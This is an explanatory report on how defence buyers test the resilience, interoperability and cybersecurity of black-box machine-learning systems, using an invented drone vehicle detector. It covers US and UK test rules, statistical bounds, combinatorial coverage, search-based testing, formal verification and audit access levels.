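# Testing the resilience, interoperability and cybersecurity of black-box machine-learning systems in defence acquisition

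## What is being tested, and where does testing fit in a defence purchase?

Defence acquisition is the process by which a government specifies, buys, tests and fields equipment for its armed forces. More and more of that equipment contains machine-learning components, each consisting of a trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and passes on its outputs. Testers often have to treat such a component as a black box, meaning they can feed it inputs and examine the outputs but cannot see, or cannot follow, the calculations in between. This makes it hard to tell, before the equipment enters service, whether it keeps working under disruption (resilience), works with other systems (interoperability) and withstands attack (cybersecurity). The United States has published most of the rules and guidance on the subject. Its Department of Defense is now also called the Department of War,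 so recent documents may use either name.

In an invented example, an army wants a small surveillance drone that can find vehicles, and a contractor offers a detector for it. The core of the detector is a neural network, a model built from layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training. Ordinary software crops and rescales each picture from the drone's camera and passes it to the network. The network marks regions that probably contain a vehicle and gives each one a class, such as truck or tank, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software, also ordinary, calculates each region's map position from the drone's position and camera angle, then sends the position, class and score to the army's command system in a short message. An officer sees "truck, 0.87" on a screen and decides what to do. The contractor delivers the detector as a sealed package and does not share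 the network's settings or the training pictures.

### Learned and written software

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. To write rules for finding trucks, the programmer would have to describe, in terms of pixels, how a truck looks from above in every season and from every angle. Machine-learning developers instead collect many examples and run a procedure that corrects the model when its output is wrong. The resulting rules are spread across the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a large language model billions, and these parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. The guidebook treats older rule-based AI,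 such as expert systems and grammar checkers, as "just software" that can be tested with standard methods.

One practical loss is traceability. Engineers on a conventional project trace each requirement through more detailed requirements to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) acknowledges that in machine learning this trace often breaks at the most detailed level. Suppose the army asks for a detector that recognises trucks under camouflage netting. No identifiable part of the network implements that requirement. The closest thing to an implementation is the training pictures of trucks under nets, so the data themselves become something to inspect and test.

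Training also involves chance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to allow for the possibility that several training runs on the same data will produce different models. Two detectors with the same name and training pictures may therefore be different products.

The drone detector was built with supervised learning. People labelled the vehicles in the training pictures, and training adjusted the network to bring its outputs closer to those labels. Test rules often cover two other kinds of AI separately. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices to reach a goal, with no known correct answer for each step. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content.

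### Two senses of "black box"

People use the phrase for two different problems, opacity and restricted access, and either can occur without the other.

Opacity means that nobody can interpret the system's calculations, even with full access to them. If the army's own laboratory had trained the detector, its engineers would have every parameter, training picture and line of code, but they still might not be able to say why the network mistook a particular barn for a tank. The Ministry of Defence accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible, even for people who understand well how the system was designed and trained. It concludes that it has to rely more on testing.

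Restricted access means that the supplier withholds the calculations. For example, the contractor might also sell a route planner that a programmer wrote by hand as a few thousand lines of rules about slopes, bridges and road surfaces. Any competent engineer could follow those rules, but the contractor supplies only the compiled program. The army's testers can again examine only inputs and outputs, this time for purely commercial reasons.

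The drone detector has both problems, and they have different remedies. A contract that secures more data rights can give the buyer access to more of what the supplier withholds, but it cannot make a hundred million parameters readable.

### Resilience, interoperability and cybersecurity

Resilience is the ability to keep performing a task during disruption, or to resume it afterwards. If a jammer cuts the drone's satellite positioning for two minutes, the detector might keep reporting with a warning that positions are approximate, or stop reporting and resume later. It might also keep reporting the trucks in the wrong place without the warning, which is worse than sending no reports.

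Resilience is easily confused with reliability and robustness. Reliability is correct operation, within agreed limits, in the conditions for which the buyer bought the system. Robustness is the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance whatever the input or setting. A detector could be reliable over dry roads in summer and restart within seconds of a power failure, which is a form of resilience, but still lack robustness because it performs unacceptably badly over snow.

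Official definitions of these terms differ. The Ministry of Defence treats reliability, robustness, security and resilience as separate qualities, and defines resilience as the ability to manage and recover from failure. In the Department of Defense's operational test manual, the definition of "reliable" includes withstanding errors and recovering quickly from interruptions. A contract that demands a "reliable" detector without defining the word could therefore commit the supplier to a recovery test under the American definition but not the British one.

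Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange information and use it correctly for a shared task. Correct use is easy to neglect. The message "truck, 0.87" may arrive intact, and an officer may read it as an 87 per cent chance that a truck is there, but the neural network's arithmetic does not guarantee that the score is an accurate probability. If only 60 in 100 such reports turn out to be right, the officer will overestimate the chance of a truck even though the systems exchanged the message successfully.

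Cybersecurity is the system's ability to withstand deliberate attack. The Department of Defense manual defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to cause harm, along with proper control over who can reach which data. An attacker might break into the drone's software over a network, as with any computer, or, without any network access, paint a pattern on a truck's roof that makes the detector overlook it. The result could look exactly like a truck missed because of snow. But an enemy searches for a weakness and exploits it repeatedly, so a tester cannot judge the danger well from the average miss rate in ordinary weather.

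### From requirement to fielding

An American purchase begins with a requirement, a statement of what the force needs. For two decades the services submitted their requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, and a council of senior officers validated them. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) gives 15 January 2026 as the date that system ended. Under its replacement, the council no longer validates the services' own requirements and concentrates on joint needs and those of the regional and functional commands, according to AFACPO's *CJCSM 5123.01 Manual for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council*, a summary on a site that tracks rules for Air Force acquisition staff. Bertuca (2026), in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*, also reported greater authority for the services. The army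 in the example would now largely decide for itself what its detector must do.

What a test can show depends on how the requirement is worded. A detector can fail a requirement to find nine in ten trucks in daylight from 1,500 metres with no more than one false report an hour, but not a requirement simply to "detect vehicles". The Department of Defense guidebook therefore urges testers to help write requirements and to check that a workable test programme could be built around each one.

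A programme manager then runs the purchase. A more senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides at set points whether the programme may move to its next stage. In November 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related programmes, would replace programme executive officers. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quoted him as saying that authority would run directly from the programme manager to the new executive. The Air Force made the switch on 4 July 2026 in a memorandum that also delegates milestone decision authority, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

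Early on, the programme manager and the testers draw up a test strategy, often called a test and evaluation master plan. It specifies the tests, the data they will use and the decisions they will inform. The operational test manual requires the working group that supports this strategy to include experts in AI or autonomy, learning models and their data.

Developmental testing takes place during design and build, to find faults and check the system against its specification. For the detector, it might start with stored pictures whose contents the testers know, move to the drone's own computer, and end with flights over a range where soldiers have parked trucks. The contractor does much of this work, and government testers examine it or run their own tests. Programme managers use the results to have faults fixed. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must approve the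 developmental test strategy for some of the largest programmes, and gives the milestone decision authority an independent analysis for other programmes under developmental oversight. The Pentagon's central AI office, which issues guidance on testing AI, has moved under the same under secretary, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Cyber testing at this stage has had its own manual since 25 February 2026, which AFACPO summarises as policy and procedure for structured tests across a system's life.

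Two formal decisions draw on the results of these tests. The first is certification, in which a responsible authority declares that a system meets a stated requirement. The programme manager must obtain the necessary certificates from other bodies. The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a test organisation within the department, grants the certificate for joint interoperability. The second decision is whether to permit the system to connect to a network. In the United States, this permission is called an authorization to operate. An authorising official, a senior person who formally accepts the security risk, reviews the evidence and grants or refuses permission. The detector needs this permission before it sends messages over a live military network, and temporary permission may cover trials.

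In operational testing, real users operate the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it can do its mission. Each service has an operational test agency, and a central office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the programmes on its oversight list and reviews their test plans. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), the cyber part of an operational test includes operators, maintainers, network defenders, administrators, the help desk, and other systems that exchange information with the one under test. An operational test of the detector needs a reconnaissance platoon flying the drone, soldiers hiding vehicles from it, and a working command post at the other end of the radio link. Where it applies, live-fire testing adds evidence on whether the system survives attack and, for weapons, how lethal it is.

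The testers then report, and the milestone decision authority decides whether to produce and field the system. The interoperability certificate, the permission to connect and the production decision rest on different evidence. The detector could have the first two and still miss half the trucks, since neither depends on how many trucks it finds.

### Faster routes

That sequence is for major equipment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.02, Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) lets programmes follow other pathways, and the department has issued separate instructions for the middle tier of acquisition, urgent needs, software, business systems and services. The middle tier skips traditional steps to produce prototypes and field new equipment quickly. The urgent pathway is for needs that cannot wait for a normal programme, and the software pathway is for products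 that are updated frequently.

A faster route does not always have weaker test policy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, compared the US Department of Defense's policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use digital replicas and collect user feedback throughout. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the auditors found some of these practices in the policies for the software and urgent pathways, but found them largely missing from those for the major and middle-tier pathways, which account for most weapons spending.

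The middle tier looks the most exposed, because it also gets little central scrutiny. By February 2026 the operational test office, after deep staff cuts, had only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Officials in that office told the GAO that the services could use this and similar pathways to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires. The GAO presented this as a risk and did not identify a fielded system with a defect that testing had missed. An army could well buy the drone through the middle tier, then, without the central office reviewing its test plan.

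The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a further shortcut, specific to AI. It set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. Most of the detailed rules for machine learning exist only in departmental manuals, so the board can waive them. The strategy also called for adopting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary that supports removing many of the old requirements, objects to the shortened evaluation, arguing that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it.

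### The test rules written for AI

The 2025 developmental test guidebook gives government test teams advice on datasets, the models trained on them and the systems that contain those models, and explains how AI changes their work at each stage. One part covers methods specific to machine learning, including ways to see partly inside a model and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish facts about behaviour that trials alone cannot. Another deals with people outside the test community: contracting staff, requirement writers, designers, and those who certify or accredit systems. The Department of Defense describes the guidebook as the test community's current consensus and expects to revise it. The department has left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases.

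Unlike the guidebook, which is advisory, DoD Manual 5000.101 is binding. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and belongs to a family of operational test rules under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Testers must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its users, so a good score for the network alone is not enough. The manual also requires separate datasets. Developers train on one, tune on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent dataset that shares no items with the others and that the developers never see. It must represent operations realistically and include examples unlike the training data. For the drone, this could mean pictures that the army takes over its own ranges, some of them in snow, and does not share with the contractor. Without such a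 dataset, the contractor could tune the detector, deliberately or not, to the pictures used to judge it.

Programme managers must also ensure that operational testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. The drone contractor, as described, supplies neither, so the army would have to require them in the contract or explain to its testers why it had not.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where the Department of Defense considers test procedures most mature, and it expressly does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It therefore covers the detector but not the frontier models for which the January 2026 strategy sets a 30-day adoption target, because those models are generative. As issued, the manual offers no operational test procedure for these models, even though they have the shortest time for evaluation.

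Britain's nearest equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, whose first part is the *Dependable Artificial Intelligence* directive of November 2024. It has a wider scope than the American manual and covers large language models in personnel systems, reinforcement learning in command systems and object detection in surveillance, which would include the drone detector. The Ministry of Defence requires tests across the full range of a system's intended conditions, including the edges, and proof that it behaves safely beyond them. A separate team must verify the model with its own data. The ministry must be as confident in a supplier's AI as in AI built in-house, and its teams may have to create extra checks where the supplier's evidence falls short. If the uncertainty is still too great, they must not adopt the system. The level of approval rises with the ethical risk that remains after safeguards.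 Minor and moderate cases stay within the buying organisation, major ones go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

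The ministry concedes in the directive's cover note that much of this is a goal to work towards, because many supporting tools are still in development. According to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, the second part of the publication, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public. A supplier without access can read what the ministry requires but not the detailed method for rating the risk.

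## Why do passed tests say little about untested cases?

A test programme can examine only a sample of the situations a system might meet. The army can fly its drone over a few hundred parked vehicles, cut the satellite signal a few dozen times and send a few thousand messages to a command post, but it then has to judge how the detector will behave in situations it never tried. That judgement is fairly safe for most equipment, because physics limits how much can change between one trial and the next. It is much less safe for a neural network, whether the army is testing resilience, interoperability or cybersecurity. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of assessing all three to the complexity and black-box nature of these systems.

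Testers cannot try every possible input. A greyscale image only ten pixels wide and ten high, with 256 possible brightness levels for each pixel, can take more than 10^240 forms. Most of these are meaningless speckle, but there are still far too many images that show a truck to list them all.

Programmers of conventional software partly address this problem by measuring how much of the code their tests have run and writing more tests for the rest. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict standard for this kind of coverage, and that the standard does not suit neural networks. A network puts every picture through almost the same arithmetic, so one photograph of one truck can run nearly all the code, and the tester still does not know how the network will handle the next photograph.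 Any useful measure of how thorough a test has been must take account of the inputs.

### Design of experiments

Defence testers usually choose inputs through design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for getting the most information from a small number of trials. They list the conditions likely to matter, pick a few settings for each, run trials at selected combinations and fit an equation to the results.

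Suppose the army tests the detector at two distances and in two kinds of light. At noon it finds 96 per cent of trucks from 500 metres and 88 per cent from 1,500 metres. At dusk it finds 90 and 78 per cent. The greater distance lowers the detection rate by 8 percentage points at noon and 12 at dusk, so the two conditions interact. The army would have missed this if it had varied one condition at a time. An equation fitted to these results can also predict the detection rate between the tested distances, such as 92 per cent at noon from 1,000 metres. Repeated trials at each tested point show how much the results vary, and the tester uses that variation to calculate a margin of error for the prediction.

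The prediction assumes that performance changes continuously between the tested points and that the scatter at those points is a fair guide to the error between them. Optics gives good reason to believe both assumptions for a camera lens. The Department of Defense warns in its developmental test guidebook that neither is safe for machine learning, so design of experiments tends to overestimate how predictable such a system is and to miss its worst behaviour. The detector could find 92 per cent of trucks from 1,000 metres, as predicted, but miss nearly all of them from 1,140 metres because the network happens to fail on trucks of exactly that size in the picture. Extra test points make the gaps smaller, but a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of conditions can still fall between two of them.

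Most neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the pixels always produces a small change in the score. However, the function may be so steep that a change too slight for a person to notice moves the score from well above the reporting threshold to well below it. An error margin calculated from four tested points does not show how steep the function is elsewhere.

Design of experiments remains useful for measuring average performance. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods, and having a red team search for the worst cases, using the result of each attempt to plan the next. Two detectors that each find 95 per cent of trucks can pose different risks to a commander. If one misses trucks at random, a convoy of ten will almost certainly produce at least eight reports. If the other misses only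 trucks with one kind of canvas roof, which make up 5 per cent of the test set, a convoy of those trucks can pass undetected.

### Flight envelopes and scattered failures

Testers of physical equipment usually summarise their results as a performance envelope, the set of limits within which the equipment works. For an aircraft, these could be ranges of altitude and speed and a list of permitted weather conditions. Inside the envelope, behaviour mostly changes gradually, and engineers know where to expect exceptions. An aircraft's handling can change abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice links become much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The guidebook gives both examples and adds that in most cases no theory predicts where a machine-learning model's behaviour will change abruptly.

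A model's failures can be scattered throughout the range of conditions for which the army bought the drone, not just near its limits, and the model may perform well in similar conditions. Such a pattern is hard to find and hard to explain to operators. A pilot can remember "not above 12,000 metres", but there may be no comparable rule for a detector that fails at some combinations of sun angle, distance and roof colour with nothing obvious in common.

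Brittleness, a large change in output from a very small change in input, also makes failures hard to reproduce. If the detector misses a truck on Tuesday and the crew flies the same route on Wednesday, slight differences in the sun's position and the airframe's vibration will change the pixels, and the detector may find the truck. The guidebook calls this practical irreproducibility, because testers may be unable to recreate the exact input that reached the model. They could replay the failure from a recording of those pixels, but a sealed package may offer no way to make one.

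### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the detector has passed 300 trials without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 4.9 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore pass all 300 trials less than 5 per cent of the time, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6 per cent.

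Tighter bounds soon require many trials. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the army needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The last column of this table gives the chance that random trials would expose a fault affecting 1 input in 10,000.

| Random trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of hitting a fault that affects 1 input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
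| 2,995 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 95% |

A thousand random tests would have a more than 90% chance of missing such a fault. Few armies could afford 1,000 drone flights over real vehicles, let alone 29,956. Seif and colleagues list limited samples, time and money among the persistent weaknesses in defence testing, and propose combining evidence from tests of varying realism, from stored pictures and simulation to live trials. Stored pictures can provide enough tests, but the bound then applies only to stored pictures, not to live flights.

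These calculations also make assumptions that real tests often violate. The trials must be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 300 in ten seconds, but if they all show the same truck from nearly the same angle, they count as little more than one trial. The trials must also be a random sample of the conditions of service. If 290 took place in summer and 10 in snow, the snow trials alone can only support an upper bound of 26 per cent on the error rate in snow. Somebody must know the right answer for each trial, which is easy when soldiers have parked the trucks but much harder with pictures from a real operation. The detector must also stay the same, because the old count does not strictly apply to a retrained model.

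Reliability engineers often use the average time between failures, which suits parts that wear out. Software does not wear out, and the guidebook describes errors in machine-learning outputs as unpredictable in both timing and size. It says testers should define new measures of reliability and keep a system's whole failure history.

The upper bound covers only inputs that arise in ordinary circumstances, and an adversary deliberately breaks the second assumption by choosing the inputs. Suppose 1 truck in 10,000 has a roof pattern that causes a miss. The fault would hardly matter in peacetime, but if enemy engineers discover the pattern and paint it on 40 trucks, the detector can miss all 40. More random trials would make the army surer of the 1 in 10,000 rate, but that rate no longer applies when the enemy chooses the pattern. A backdoor trigger known only to its maker could turn up even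 less often in random testing.

### Combinations of conditions

Many failures occur only when several ordinary conditions coincide. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of an accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck. Combinatorial testing is meant to produce such coincidences during the test.

If the ground, the light, the distance and the truck's concealment each have three settings, testing every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 flights. Nine flights are enough to include every pair of settings from two different conditions.

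| Flight | Ground | Light | Distance | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | Noon | 500 m | None |
| 2 | Grass | Overcast | 1,000 m | Netting |
| 3 | Grass | Dusk | 1,500 m | Trees |
| 4 | Bare earth | Noon | 1,000 m | Trees |
| 5 | Bare earth | Overcast | 1,500 m | None |
| 6 | Bare earth | Dusk | 500 m | Netting |
| 7 | Snow | Noon | 1,500 m | Netting |
| 8 | Snow | Overcast | 500 m | Trees |
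| 9 | Snow | Dusk | 1,000 m | None |

The four conditions can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of settings, which makes 54 pairs of settings. Each flight includes six of these pairs and none is repeated, so the nine flights cover all 54. If the detector fails whenever snow and netting occur together, it will fail on flight 7, but if it fails only when snow, netting and dusk occur together, it will pass all nine flights. The nine flights include only 36 of the 108 possible triples of settings, and the army would need at least 27 flights to include them all.

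The method has limits even for pairs. Flight 7 is a single trial of snow with netting, and one success shows only that the detector does not always fail there. The table also leaves out every value between the chosen settings, such as 1,140 metres. The guidebook therefore lists both design of experiments and tables like this one, which statisticians call covering arrays, among the techniques that may not capture the full range of a machine-learning system's behaviour.

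Combinatorial methods may be more valuable for examining data. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a chosen size, such as pairs or triples, that appear in a set of tests. The army can calculate this for any collection of pictures labelled for ground, light and other conditions, including old exercise footage that nobody planned as a test.

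Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to compare two datasets in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. Their measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that when test data is compared with training data, 0 means that every combination in the test data also occurs in the training data and 1 means that none does. In the drone example, suppose the training pictures contain every pair of settings except those with snow. Of the 54 pairs that the drone will meet, 9 are missing, so the score is 0.17. For triples, 27 of 108 are missing and the score rises to 0.25.

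Lanus and colleagues tried the measure on transfer learning, in this case predicting how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) summarises their finding as a link between greater coverage and better model performance. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to show that coverage can help testers pick test sets that put a model under strain. It deliberately uses only simple features of the inputs and outputs, so that a buyer with no rights to the model can apply the method. The drone's buyers are in that position, but to compare their own pictures with the contractor's training set they would still need that set or a description of its contents.

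A combination that occurs only once in the training data may have no effect on the model, so in a later pilot study Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted how often combinations occurred and examined the effect of uneven counts. They used an open-source dataset and several classical learning algorithms. Uneven counts sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard methods of ranking features by importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. The army therefore could not assume that a thousand more pictures of trucks in snow would fix a weakness in snow.

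Critics of earlier coverage measures objected that most possible combinations never occur in nature. Comparing two real datasets largely avoids this problem because it ignores combinations that appear in neither. The comparison still depends on the labels, so if nobody recorded whether the trucks had wet roofs, a detector that fails on wet roofs will look well covered. The evidence so far, from digits and a pilot with classical algorithms, supports using coverage to warn that a model is entering unfamiliar conditions, but does not yet support estimating a failure rate from a coverage score. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) also proposes using coverage as a warning.

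### Searching for the worst case

Search-based testing uses each result to choose the next input, whereas random trials and planned tables fix the inputs in advance. For example, the tester starts with a picture of a truck that the detector scores at 0.87. A search program brightens the picture slightly and the score falls to 0.84, so it keeps the change. It then rotates the picture by one degree and the score rises, so it undoes the rotation and tries the other direction. The search continues until the detector no longer detects the truck or the time runs out.

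Seif and colleagues describe a tool called DeepTest that works in roughly this way, using realistic changes to brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation. Its greedy search always takes the step that looks best at the moment, so it can get stuck when no single step helps but two together would. The guidebook recommends search methods for finding inputs on which a model is undependable. It notes that the automated tools all rely on an accredited simulation, so for the drone somebody would first have to show that simulated trucks resemble real ones closely enough.

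A search works better with access to the model. With the network's parameters, a program can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the score. It can then adjust every pixel at once in the most damaging direction. Without the parameters, it has to find damaging changes by trial and error.

An annual competition for tools that check neural networks offers a rough comparison. Each problem consists of a network and a claim about its behaviour, and a tool must either prove the claim or find a counterexample, an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. One of them, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box, spreading sample inputs evenly over the permitted range and then searching near those that gave the most extreme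 outputs. Another, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic and begins by following gradients.

In a test of 1,080 claims about small sentence-classifying networks with 30 inputs each, SuperSimple found 662 violations, as many as any other tool, while SobolBox, a black-box tool, found 203. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, SobolBox found 42 of 47 violations and SuperSimple found 38. Black-box search seems to work well with a handful of inputs and worse as the number grows, so it would probably struggle with a detector that takes thousands of pixels as input. These results cover only one black-box tool, which had 20 seconds for each sentence problem, and a tester who allowed more time might find considerably more violations.

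A failure found by search proves that the system can fail, and the army can replay it to the contractor. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that none exist. For another part of the competition, the designers hid counterexamples where gradient searches have trouble finding them. SuperSimple found none in 60 problems, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Search results also don't give a failure rate, because the search looks specifically for failures. A search that finds 20 pictures the system gets wrong may have passed over millions it gets right.

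### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. For the detector, a typical claim would be that the network still reports a truck if each pixel in one particular photograph changes by at most 1 brightness step in 255. A proof covers every such variant of the photograph, and even a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image has about 5 × 10^47 of them, counting whole steps only.

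The leading tools calculate limits on what each part of the network can produce and carry those limits forward, layer by layer. In a toy example, the network has a single input, *x*, between 0 and 1. One unit calculates *x* − 0.5, another calculates 0.5 − *x*, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is their sum. The claim to check is that the output never exceeds 0.6.

Each unit can reach 0.5 at most, so a simple calculation puts the sum at no more than 1, which is too loose to prove the claim. The calculation does not account for the fact that the two units can never reach 0.5 together. The tool therefore splits the range. The first unit gives 0 when *x* is between 0 and 0.5, and the second gives 0 when *x* is between 0.5 and 1, so the sum is at most 0.5 in each half. Both halves satisfy the claim, so it holds for every input. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound.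 A large network may need an enormous number of splits, and a tool that runs out of time neither proves nor disproves the claim.

The proof covers every input in the stated range and none outside it. That range can be wide when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. One group of 12 problems involves simple control tasks with two to six inputs. The claims cover every state within fixed limits, and three tools solved all 12. For pictures, the range is usually tiny. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone in a light wind moves much further than that between two pictures. Similarly, a proof about small changes to a photograph of a truck on grass does not cover a photograph of a truck in snow, because nearly every pixel is different.

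The competition includes one simplified object detector, which is the entry most similar to the drone's detector. Its designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and reduced the pictures to 52 by 52 pixels. The claim is that, under limited changes to the picture, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The claim does not cover the object's position on a map.

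VGGNet-16, an image classifier, was the largest network in the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It has 138 million parameters, and the claims about it covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The guidebook cites a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many. The competition also includes vision transformers, which share the basic design of large language models. The designers shrank these to at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are so hard to verify.

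The number of parameters only partly indicates how hard it is to settle a claim about a network. In 2026 the best tools settled 20 of 21 claims about image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. On image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, the best tool settled 160 of 200 claims within 100 seconds each, after the easiest cases had been excluded. The detector in the example has more parameters and more inputs than any of these networks, with a hundred million parameters and a full camera picture as its input.

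Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but the network loses some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of small colour photographs trained in this way. One was right on 83.5 per cent of test pictures, and for 66.0 per cent a tool could also prove that the answer stayed right under any change of up to 2 brightness steps in 255 at each pixel. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps was right on only 57.2 per cent, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. Buyers who require proven robustness should therefore expect a detector that misses more trucks in ordinary conditions.

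Verification tools are software and can contain bugs. In 2026 the competition organisers judged 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers to be incorrect or to lack a valid counterexample. Many tools also analyse a system as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round numbers, so a claim that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic may fail on the drone's own processor.

Above all, proving a claim about a network requires access to its parameters. Entrants in verification competitions receive each network as a file with all its parameters, but the drone's contractor does not supply such a file. The army could run a black-box searcher like SobolBox, but its developer accepts that a "no violation" verdict is not a proof. To get a proof, the army would have to rely on the contractor to run a verification tool, or require in the contract that an independent laboratory receive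 the parameters and run one.

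## How much can testers learn from outside the model?

The tests the army can run depend on what the drone's contractor shares. The contractor might share only the detector's reports, or it might also share the confidence scores, the training pictures and documents, or the network's parameters and code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares the techniques that each kind of access allows in an audit, a structured check of an AI system. The table adapts this comparison to the detector.

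| What the army has | Tests it can run | What it still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Pictures with known contents, searches for failures by hand, attacks designed on a substitute model | How close the detector came to giving a different answer, and why it failed |
| Outputs with confidence scores | Checks of scores against actual success rates, searches guided by the score | Exact gradients, or proof about inputs nobody tried |
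| Documents and training data | Searches for gaps, wrong labels and poisoned pictures, checks for test pictures that leaked into training | What the network learned from the data |
| Parameters and code | Gradient searches, retraining experiments, study of internal signals, formal proofs | A full explanation of a large network, or its performance in the field without live trials |

Testers who see only a model's outputs can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. If they turn an overhead picture upside down, for example, the detector should find the same number of trucks. If it finds four before and two after, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody has counted the trucks. The Department of Defense lists metamorphic testing among the software test methods that also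 work for machine learning. The method cannot catch consistent errors, such as a truck that the detector misses in both orientations.

Confidence scores show which objects the model nearly missed. A truck that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99 look the same in a list of detections without scores, but the model might miss the first in slightly worse light. Testers can also use scores to estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time. For a picture with 150,528 input values, the simplest version of this takes more than 150,000 queries, whereas a tester with the parameters can calculate the exact gradient in one pass back through the network. If the package reports only scores above a threshold, testers also can't use the score to guide their search once the truck drops off the list.

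Training data and documents help testers decide where to look for problems. If the contractor's evaluation covered daylight thoroughly but barely tested dusk, the army can concentrate its test flights on dusk. The training images may also contain errors that the contractor missed. Casper and colleagues cite audits of popular training datasets that found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, which earlier users had overlooked.

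Testers who have a network's parameters can disturb its internal signals as well as its input, retrain it on a few new examples to see what behaviour appears, or look for signs that it represents a particular concept. But Casper and colleagues say that detailed accounts of how networks work cover simple tasks, and that extending them to large models is an unsolved problem.

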